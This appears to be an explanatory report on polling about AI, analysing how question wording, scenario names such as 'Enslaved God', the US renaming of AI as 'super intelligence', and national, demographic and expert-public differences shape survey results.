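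Believing that an AI can suffer may also change how much control people want over it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which describing an AI as sentient made people see it as more autonomous. This effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. Autonomy also increased people's sense of threat more than sentience did. So a pollster who tells respondents that an AI can suffer may make them both kinder to it and more likely to want an off-switch. To separate these reactions, the pollster would have to ask some people about an AI that suffers but can't act on its own, and others about one that acts on its own but feels nothing.

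An AI that feels nothing would also let our respondent avoid her dilemma, since she could control it completely without wronging it. So she has a reason to support a ban on sentient AI even if she would welcome superintelligence, provided that a machine can outperform us at everything without being sentient. But the ban would work only if somebody could tell which AIs are sentient, and in late 2024, 38 per cent of the main AIMS sample were not sure whether sentient AIs already existed.

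## How question wording and scenario labels change the answers

In autumn 2026, nearly half of Americans in one poll chose to pause AI development, but hardly any chose to stop it in another poll that also offered a slowdown. Because the polls offered different choices, the gap doesn't show that pollsters can get any answer they like. We need to know what the wording changed before we attribute a difference between polls to it.

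### Framing, information and different questions

Changing a question's wording can change what it measures. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent said yes. When it broadened the question to AI use in any business function, the figure rose to about 18 per cent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). A bakery that makes its bread without AI but writes its job advertisements with a chatbot should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the figure could rise without any business changing how it used AI.

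Some wording changes give respondents new information. Suppose a pollster asks half of a sample whether governments should ban superintelligence, and asks the other half the same question with the words "which might escape human control" added. If the added words turn a respondent who has never thought about that danger against superintelligence, she has learned something relevant, as she might from a newspaper, so her change is not purely a framing effect. A computer scientist who has worried about loss of control for ten years learns nothing new from the added words. If they change his answer, that is a framing effect, caused by drawing his attention to one danger or by suggesting which answer the pollster wants.

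The pollster sees only the average effect of the added words. Suppose they raise support for a ban by 10 points, and half the sample already knew about the danger. If support rises by 4 points among people who knew and by 16 among people who didn't, the 4 points can't come from new information. If the wording itself sways both groups equally, the other 12 points in the second group reflect what those people learned. A government that wants to know what people think has good reason to discount the effect of the wording itself, but it should take the 12 points seriously, as long as the claim about escape is true.

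To separate the effect of information from the effect of wording, a researcher has to find out what people already knew, or give everyone the same facts and vary only the words that follow. The choice of facts still matters, because a pollster who truthfully lists five dangers and no benefits informs people but also steers them toward a negative answer.

### Experiments that changed only the words

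Researchers can measure a framing effect most cleanly by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The few such experiments on AI have mostly shown small effects or none.

In the older American survey, 2,000 people rated how much they agreed that a technology needs careful management. Each person was randomly assigned to read about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". Overall, 82 per cent agreed. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the average was 1.49 for AI, 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 points lower for robots. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. For robots, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 points lower than AI to 0.01 points higher, which rules out a large effect.

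The wording did matter in another part of the survey, where each person saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and chose which of ten technologies used it. The term affected how often people picked nine of the ten, including Google Translate and industrial robots. So people associated the terms with different technologies, but they thought AI and robots both need careful management.

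The same survey varied the time scale in a question about whether AI would create or destroy jobs. Some people were asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, and others were given no date. Their average answers differed by at most 0.15 points, again within the range of chance. This is weak evidence about how dates affect views of humanity's long-run future, since people may feel differently about losing their jobs in 50 years and being replaced as a species in 5,000.

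Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of language that attributes human characteristics to machines, which critics have long argued misleads the public. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific and had each read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. They edited each text into two versions with the same substance. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

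People answered questions before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues calculated the effect of the language as:

(after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

This calculation cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the later questions being harder. The final sample had 815 people, 718 of whom read one of these four texts.

The researchers then used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as probable if the language made no difference as if it made one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, fear of losing control and AI's overall impact on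 society. They were inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would equal human teachers.

The evidence was more mixed for language models alone. Seven of the 13 measures gave evidence of no effect, and five were inconclusive, including fear of losing control. The measure about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect, but chance might produce about one such result in 13.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's capabilities with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society more negatively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible, but this part of the study only compared one group's answers before and after reading. The questions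 about safety testing also differed between the two rounds, which might explain some of the apparent loss of confidence.

Even the alarming articles produced no clear evidence of a change in people's fear of losing control. The study therefore hasn't shown that its measure of this fear can detect a change within one session, so the lack of an effect from human-like language is weaker evidence here than for the other outcomes. Hou and colleagues also warn that such language could affect people gradually. Participants had already encountered plenty of it before the study, so a few more pages may not have added much.

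Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on the word "superintelligence" or on the names given to whole future scenarios. Most people have used a chatbot but nobody has lived under an AI government, so wording might matter more in questions about such futures, where people have less experience to check a slanted description against.

### Comparing separate polls

It is very hard to tell how much of a gap in answers comes from wording unless respondents are randomly assigned to different wordings. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) repeated questions from earlier polls. They surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 and weighted the results to match the population.

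| Question | Earlier poll (%) | Elsey and Moss (%) | Main change in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a pause on some AI research | 58–61 (YouGov) | 51 | "Some" technology leaders back it, others disagree |
| Want a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs | 55 (Monmouth) | 70 | Very little |
| Expect more good than harm from AI | 9 (Monmouth) | 48 | More answer options and a different description of AI |

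One of YouGov's versions of the pause question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it. Elsey and Moss wrote only that some had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They suggest that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. It may, but 60 per cent still supported the pause in a YouGov version that included a short opposing statement. Despite these differences, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version.

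We can't determine the effect of wording from the table alone. The two polls asked about regulation in almost the same words, only about three months apart, but support differed by 15 points. That gap is larger than the one on the pause, where the wording changed more. Differences in sampling, news or question order could therefore explain the whole gap on the pause.

The most striking contrast is in the share of optimists, which was 9 per cent in Monmouth's poll and 48 per cent in Elsey and Moss's. In Monmouth's poll, 46 per cent expected equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 19 per cent in Elsey and Moss's. Elsey and Moss offered finer gradations, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. But if the new options only drew people away from the middle, they can account for at most 27 points of the 39-point difference in optimism. Elsey and Moss point out that Monmouth described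 AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people think of hostile robots. Hou and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that explanation, but the phrase might matter more in a single question than in a long article.

Questions about worry are also hard to interpret, because people can read the same word in several ways. In YouGov's poll, 46 per cent were at least somewhat "concerned" that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss note that respondents could have meant that this was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. They asked instead how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72 per cent said a little or not at all. The two results are compatible, because people can believe extinction would be terrible but rarely think about it.

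### The names of Tegmark's futures

Tegmark's scenario names combine framing with information, and nobody seems to have tested how they affect votes.

The word "enslaved" in "Enslaved God" suggests that the AI wants to be free and that its owners wrong it, but Conn's summary doesn't establish either point. A respondent who believes the AI feels nothing might want humans to control a superintelligence but be unwilling to choose a scenario described as slavery, and a religious respondent might dislike the word "God". Some of the 83 per cent who agreed in FLI's 2026 poll that humanity should stay in control of AI might reject a similar arrangement under Tegmark's name for it.

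"Benevolent Dictator" combines a favorable word with an unfavorable one, so it is hard to guess whether the name increases or reduces the scenario's votes. The rest of Conn's summary doesn't establish that the AI means well, so anyone who removes "Benevolent" has to say so elsewhere to describe the same future.

The label "1984" reminds people who know George Orwell's novel of torture and falsified newspapers, neither of which Conn mentions, while to others it is just a past year. People who vote on the same list may therefore be judging different futures.

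Two of the scenarios might read like this in more neutral words:

| Original name | Neutral name | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved God | Superintelligence under human direction | Humans restrict what a superintelligent AI can do and decide how to use its abilities. The results may be good or bad, depending on who those humans are. |
| Benevolent Dictator | Government by AI | A superintelligent AI sets strict rules for society and enforces them, with the aim of benefiting people. Everyone knows this, and most people approve. |

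These versions are not perfectly neutral either. "Direction" may sound too gentle for a being that could suffer in confinement, and "government" may sound more legitimate than "dictator". A researcher could ask supporters and opponents of each future to check the wording, and keep only wording that both groups accept as fair.

To measure the effect of a name, the researcher would show everyone the same neutral description and choose at random whether the original name or the neutral one appeared above it. Because the description already contains the facts, any difference in votes would be close to a pure framing effect. Suppose 8 per cent of 1,000 people chose the scenario when it was called "Enslaved God", and 14 per cent of another 1,000 chose it under the neutral name. The margin of error for the difference is:

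1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/1000 + 0.14 × 0.86/1000) ≈ 0.027

The neutral name would then have gained 6 points, give or take 2.7.

The researcher should decide at random, separately for each of the 12 scenarios, whether a respondent sees the original name or a neutral one. If all the names were replaced together, the "Enslaved God" scenario might gain votes only because the Libertarian Utopia had lost the word "Utopia". With 2,000 respondents, about 1,000 would see each version of every name. Testing 12 names also requires a stricter standard of proof than usual. If no name had any effect, 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce at least one false alarm about 46 per cent of the time. Dividing the 5 per cent by 12 keeps that risk below 5 per cent.

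### People who answer without an opinion

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on AI safety, 71 per cent of people agreed with a statement supporting regulation that slows AI, and 37 per cent agreed with a statement opposing it. Because these figures add up to 108 per cent, they allow a rough estimate of how many people agree with whatever statement they read. If those people agreed with both statements and everyone else agreed with exactly one, they make up 8 per cent of the sample. Removing them lowers support from 71 to 63 per cent, still a majority, and opposition from 37 to 29 per cent. If some people disagreed with both statements, the share who agreed with both must be larger than 8 per cent.

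Option order has a similar effect. People who read a list without thinking hard tend to pick an early option, while people who hear one over the telephone tend to remember the last. In its 2026 survey, FLI always put the more cautious statement first. If 10 per cent of the sample had ticked that statement without reading further, swapping the order would have changed the result on human control from 77 per cent against 11 to 67 against 21. FLI could have avoided this problem by randomising the order, as Sargent and colleagues did.

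A poll without a "don't know" option can show more support and more opposition than a poll with one, even when opinion is the same, because people who have no opinion must guess or skip the question. In the older American survey, about 11 per cent said they didn't know whether AI, robots or both needed careful management, and about a quarter didn't know how AI would affect jobs.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied people who give opinions they don't really hold. He analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On an abstract question about government involvement in electric power and housing, many people switched sides between interviews, with no overall trend. Converse concluded that a minority had stable views and the rest answered almost as if tossing a coin. Under this model, if 70 per cent of people give the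 same answer to a yes/no question twice, only 40 per cent have a stable opinion. The other 60 per cent are guessing, and half of them give the same answer twice by chance.

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. Many of those who gave one probably assumed that the law was real and answered according to how they felt about the government.

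People could easily treat superintelligence the same way. Someone who has never heard of it may say that nobody should build it because she dislikes technology companies. Her dislike is real, but we learn little from it about which long-run future she wants, and she might answer differently if the question mentioned cures for cancer instead of companies. Elsey and Moss warned that answers to their own poll might be "pseudo-opinions" because the subject is so unfamiliar.

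American polls on the speed of AI were steady between 2023 and 2026, but individuals could have switched in both directions without changing the totals. To find out whether they did, pollsters would have to ask the same people again after a few weeks. They could also test whether slanted wording mainly moves people who say they have thought little about the subject.

### The US government renames AI

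Words can also change meaning between surveys. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "super" instead of "artificial", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces its text, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in reports, websites, letters and other non-statutory documents.

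Trump's order defines "super intelligence" as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. That includes ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that someone reading a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" may not know whether it concerns today's chatbots or a machine that surpasses everyone. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which could differ from the present one.

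The Census Bureau has already put the new term into its business survey, with a note that it was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the results before and after an increase in uncertain answers:

| Does the business use AI/SI in any function? | Previous survey (%) | 19 October – 1 November 2026 (%) |
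|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| No | 65.8 | 61.9 |
| Do not know | 9.6 | 13.9 |

The new name may have confused people, but the published files don't show exactly when the wording changed, and the Bureau hasn't explained the increase in uncertain answers. The trend in AI use now depends on how we treat those answers. Use fell slightly as a share of all businesses but rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent of those that answered yes or no.

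Consecutive surveys also reach different businesses, because each business answers only once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Comparing each business's answer with its own answer 12 weeks earlier would remove that source of error, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the new name from other changes over those weeks. The Bureau could isolate the name's effect by showing the old term to a random half of businesses for a few surveys. Any gap between the two halves' answers would measure that effect, and if there were no gap, analysts could join the old and new results into one series.

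The order doesn't bind private pollsters, and many have kept the old term. On 21 November 2026, for example, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) still asked Americans about "AI". Keeping the same word makes polls about AI in general comparable over time, but it may not be enough for polls about superintelligence. Someone who opposed "superintelligence" in 2025 was probably thinking of a future machine. By 2027 she might take the word to mean the chatbot on a government website and no longer object, so the poll would show less opposition even though she fears the future machine as much as ever.

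Some people may also come to hear "super intelligence" as a political slogan. Trump has said that the White House will treat anyone who refuses the new term as an "ENEMY", according to HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență” în loc de AI*. This might make his admirers like the term more and his critics like it less. So far, only about one in 12 posts on AI by Republican politicians have used it, IBTimes UK reports. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a University of Chicago marketing professor quoted by HotNews.ro, doubts that a new name will win people over and thinks "super" sounds more worrying than "artificial". Nobody seems to have tested whether he is right.

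Pollsters can avoid much of this trouble by describing what the AI can do instead of using a label. A question about "AI that is better than every human at nearly every mental task" will mean roughly the same thing in 2027 as it did in 2025, whatever term the government uses for it.

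## Differences between countries and between groups within them

When a survey is translated for use in another country, the wording of every question changes. The respondents may also differ in age, schooling and how they tend to answer survey questions. Any of these differences can be mistaken for a difference in what the two nations want from AI.

### What a fair comparison needs

Some survey questions are hard to translate without changing their meaning. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked Americans and Chinese people how important it was to have "a sense of connection" with an AI. One translation might suggest friendship and another only contact, and the answers could differ for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about the same idea in several ways, as Ge and colleagues did.

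The samples should also represent their countries about equally well. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, 5 per cent of Indian respondents and 3 per cent of British ones were in the lowest education group. The polling company compensated by counting some respondents as 16 or 17 people, which reduced the effective sample size to about 310 for the 2,060 Indians and 440 for the 2,029 Britons. The 2,012 Americans needed much less weighting, and their effective sample size was about 1,910.

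People in different countries also use answer scales differently. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, the average answer on a seven-point scale was 5.59 in China and 5.54 in the United Kingdom. But Chinese answers varied much less (a standard deviation of 1.00 against 1.47), which suggests that fewer people chose the extremes. Among people with similar characteristics and attitudes, Chinese respondents averaged about 0.3 points lower than British ones, yet they were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose some level of agreement. Which public supports regulation more therefore depends on how much weight we give to strong agreement. Asking people to choose between two proposals mostly avoids this problem.

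Finally, people can apparently be optimistic about AI and still want somebody to control it, so optimism alone does not show which arrangement they prefer. Of the seven publics that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, the Chinese were the most optimistic about AI. They also had the highest average support for regulating it and the strongest preference for having governments rather than companies do so.

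### Control over AI and connection with it

Ge and colleagues based their predictions on a theory in cultural psychology. They expected European Americans, who they think tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings, to want to control AI. They expected Chinese people, who they think tend to see themselves as part of their surroundings, to want to connect with AI and mind less if it influences them. They expected African Americans, who they think combine both outlooks, to fall in between.

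The survey included 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each person read about one future application, such as an AI that manages a home, teaches, or detects errors on an assembly line. Participants rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5, then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores for those choices.

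| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should interact with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

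Chinese respondents cared less about control than European Americans did, but only by about half a point, and their average was still well above the middle of the scale. The gap on connection was more than twice as large, with averages of 3.81 for Chinese respondents and 2.61 for European Americans. A tendency among Chinese respondents to avoid extreme answers could explain part of the gap on control. It could not explain the gap on connection, because it might pull an average of 2.61 up towards the midpoint of 3 but not past it to 3.81. A tendency to agree with everything doesn't fit either, because it should have raised the Chinese ratings of control too.

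The last row of the table comes closest to the question of who should have the final say. The 32-point gap between Chinese and European American respondents is far too large to be due to chance, even in samples this small. But an AI that teaches fractions independently is very different from one that governs a country. People may also be happy for a machine to act independently because they assume they can switch it off.

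The Chinese respondents were younger than the European Americans (32 on average, compared with 40), and more of them were men (70 per cent, compared with 46 per cent). After Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, the groups still differed by 0.44 points on control and 1.25 on connection. Other differences between the groups may have contributed to these gaps, and 116 people recruited online are a weak basis for conclusions about China.

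### Regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's much larger experiment is a better guide to how national populations differ, although it measured policy attitudes rather than preferences about the long run. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose proposals with the named feature than proposals with the alternative. A negative number means they preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks a result that chance could plausibly explain.

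| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

British respondents chose safety-first proposals about 61 per cent of the time, and Chinese respondents chose them about half the time. Choices between safety and innovation show only how much people value one relative to the other, so Chinese respondents may care about safety as much as British respondents do but care more than them about innovation.

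People in China and India probably also have some preference for safety. When Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights, this preference became statistically significant in both countries. Careless answers could hide a stronger preference, because people who choose at random pull every result towards zero. In the Indian sample, 53 per cent failed an attention check, but leaving out those who failed hardly changed the overall pattern. Even if everyone who failed had answered at random, the preference for safety among the other Indian respondents would be only about 6 points.

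China was the only country where people preferred national to international rules. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to rank companies or foreign bodies above their own government, although doing so would have been less conspicuous because each choice combined several features. That reluctance wouldn't explain why Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive position.

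### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public participation in decisions about AI, has surveyed far more countries. Its *Global Dialogues* describes sessions in which participants spend 15 to 60 minutes discussing and answering questions about the future of AI. In the pilot, 1,200 people in 68 countries answered 40 questions in eight languages. *2024*, the organisation's review of that year's work, reports that at least 75 per cent preferred international coordination on AI to each country going its own way. At least 75 per cent would also give up significant benefits, including medical advances and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI.

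Because people were willing to give up benefits, their answers are more informative than simple agreement would be. But the answers concern the concentration of power, not whether humans or machines should hold it. A participant might reject domination by one company and be content with several AIs sharing power, or with an AI that answered to every government.

Support for coordination looks much stronger in the pilot than in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Both results can be right, because a person may want governments to coordinate and still want her own government to write the rules. But the pilot is weak evidence about particular countries, because its 1,200 respondents were spread across 68 countries, an average of about 18 per country. Even for a random sample, the margin of error for 18 people is about 23 percentage points.

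Comparisons between large groups of countries are more reliable. The project found differences of more than 15 points between the Global North and the Global South on cultural preservation and pluralism. If each region had supplied 600 people, the margin of error for a difference between them would be less than 6 points. One participant described their own culture as collectivist and feared that AI would make the world more individualistic. Questions about control and safety would miss this concern about the long-run future.

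The Global Dialogues have since grown to thousands of respondents in more than 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five participants found a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show whether the difference Ge and colleagues found on connection extends to romance.

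### Age, party and education

Among Americans, differences by age have changed quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the share who think AI does more harm than good:

| | 2023 (%) | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| All adults | 40 | 31 | 39 |

Young adults used to be less negative about AI than average and are now more negative. The share of them with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30 per cent in 2025 to 20 per cent in 2026, when 41 per cent had none. Even so, two fifths of likely voters under 40 supported AI government in the Heartland poll, so people with a low opinion of AI do not necessarily oppose it.

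Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more in favour of slowing AI down. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over, the Los Angeles Times reports. But in the Axios Harris poll of 2025, 91 per cent of baby boomers preferred getting AI right to advancing quickly, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z and 63 per cent of millennials, The Daily Beast reports. Young people have grown more pessimistic, but this explains only part of the conflict, because Gallup found they were already more negative than average by 2025. The wording probably matters as well, because older people may be especially attached to doing a job properly, whatever they think of AI.

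Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the pace of AI development than about who should control it. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important, and less likely to consider limiting environmental harm highly important. In Gallup's poll, 35 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 27 per cent of all adults.

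Many differences are smaller than these. In September 2026, CBS News found that Americans' views of AI did not closely follow age or party. Even with the 25-point gap in the AP-NORC poll, half of Republicans agreed with most Democrats. The overall share of Americans holding this view has also been fairly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts it at 63 per cent in February, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent seven months later.

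In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, otherwise similar women and men differed by only 0.01 points in their support for regulation on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.1. Education and age mattered more. Highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, and people aged 65 or over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an "elite", defined as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. However, the comparison combined all seven countries, and high incomes were more common in some samples than in others. Before weighting, 48 per cent of Indian and 35 per cent of Chinese respondents had high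 incomes, compared with about 13 per cent in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People from India and China therefore probably make up a large share of the elite group. Because the preference for safety is weak among respondents overall in those two countries, part of the apparent difference between the elite and the comparison group may be a difference between countries.

Evidence on religion is limited and hard to trust. In the Heartland poll, very religious young voters were more willing than average to let an AI determine people's rights, but the responses showed signs of careless answering.

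### Possible explanations

Ge and colleagues favour a cultural explanation, but they have not tested a crucial step in it. In a pilot study, they asked people to choose pictures showing how much a person should ideally influence the environment and how much the environment should influence the person. Chinese respondents wanted more influence from the environment than European Americans did. The people who answered questions about AI took part in a separate study, so nobody checked whether, within each group, the people who wanted the environment to influence them also wanted AI to have more autonomy.

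The African American results are a further problem. In the pilot study, African Americans and European Americans did not differ clearly in how much they wanted their environment to influence them. Yet African Americans rated connection with AI about half a point more important and were 20 percentage points more likely to want AI to have autonomy. The pilot may have been too small to detect a difference in outlook, or something other than outlook may explain the difference in views of AI.

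Culture is also a weak predictor of any one person's wish for control. Group membership, age, gender, income and familiarity with AI together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how important people considered control, after a standard statistical correction. They explained about 33 per cent of the variation in how active and influential people wanted AI to be.

Trust in government seems to have more effect on who people want to regulate AI than on whether they want regulation at all. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for regulation by government over regulation by companies, but trust had no clear effect on support for regulation in general. The pattern across countries partly fits, since respondents in India and South Africa trusted technology companies much more than their governments and had no clear preference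 between the two as regulators.

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. Most people in every age and education group shared this view, while Republicans were divided. Even so, Americans in the seven-country experiment leaned slightly towards government, perhaps because some people who expect it to fail still prefer it to the companies.

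National income alone can't explain the results. Brazil, China and South Africa are all upper-middle-income countries, but their preference for safety ranges from about 1 to 14 points. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because both countries have significant AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. This fits the table, since Brazil and South Africa have smaller AI industries and the other three countries are richer. But with only seven countries, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. Researchers could test this one by using it to predict the results in several more countries before surveying them.

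Differences in the perceived risk of AI offer a more direct explanation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as a risk had a stronger preference for safety, and the preference was weakest in China, where people were most optimistic about AI. This doesn't explain why Chinese people are more optimistic. Culture, economic growth and news coverage could all contribute.

Greater familiarity with AI does not always make people more comfortable with it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026, while attitudes became more negative. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. In Ge and colleagues' study, people who were more familiar with AI wanted both more control and more connection. The Chinese respondents were the least familiar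 with AI, so from familiarity alone we would expect them to want less connection than the Americans did, but they wanted more. Their lower familiarity would also account for only about 0.03 points of their half-point difference from European Americans on control.

### People whom the surveys miss

Lundgren and Tallberg included only one African country and none in the Middle East, Central Asia or Southeast Asia. Their samples in India and South Africa also contained few people with little education, which weighting can't fully correct.

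Online panels exclude people without internet access, who make up nearly a quarter of humanity according to ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. If a quarter of the world were offline and a survey correctly found that 75 per cent of everyone online preferred international coordination on AI, support among all people could be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent, depending on what those offline thought.

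## Differences between AI experts and the public

AI experts disagree with the public more than most groups of citizens disagree with one another. In 2024, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of all adults. The two groups differed in this forecast but gave nearly identical answers on regulation. The researchers did not ask either group which lasting relationship with AI it would prefer.

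### Who counts as an expert

Journalists and pollsters use "expert" for at least four groups, whose members know different things:

| Group | What its members know best | Main evidence about their views |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | How present methods work and where they fail | Surveys of authors, which few of those invited answer |
| Employees of leading AI companies | What unreleased systems can do and how their employers handle risks | Open letters, interviews, resignations |
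| Heads of AI companies | Their firms' plans, finances and rivals | Speeches and essays |
| Scholars of ethics or policy | Arguments about harm and fairness, and how laws work | Few surveys, mostly mixed with other experts |

The groups overlap, but it can matter a lot which one a headline refers to. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys a range of specialists, found that its median expert expected much less progress than the company heads. The public expected even less in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

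All four groups know more than most people about at least some part of what is feasible, but it is less clear that they know more about what is desirable. A surgeon can tell a singer how likely an operation is to damage her voice, but has no special knowledge of how much losing it would matter to her. Some AI developers would welcome AIs as humanity's successors, while colleagues who know just as much about neural networks are horrified by the idea.

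Technical knowledge still matters to what people should want, because most preferences depend on beliefs about what would happen. For example, a voter might want superintelligence as long as humans stay in control of it. If researchers convinced her that humans could not stay in control, she might prefer that nobody build it, even though her values had not changed.

Ethicists come closest to being experts on desirable futures. They can show someone that two of her views conflict, or that a plan would harm people she had overlooked. But they disagree about basic questions, such as whether it would be a loss if happier beings replaced humanity, so citing them can't settle which future is best.

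Many AI researchers have not thought longer than other people about life with very capable machines. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, according to the group's *FAQ*.

### Asking both sides the same questions

The figures of 56 and 17 per cent come from the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel in August 2024. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 experts, defined as people living in the United States who had written papers for or presented at any of 21 AI conferences. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technology, so the experts come from several of the groups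 above.

| | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57 | 55 |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56 | about 60 |

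The last two rows show that experts can be far more hopeful than the public yet want about as much control and regulation. However, nobody knows the make-up of the AI expert population, so McClain and colleagues could not weight the experts' answers to match it. They say the results represent only the experts who responded.

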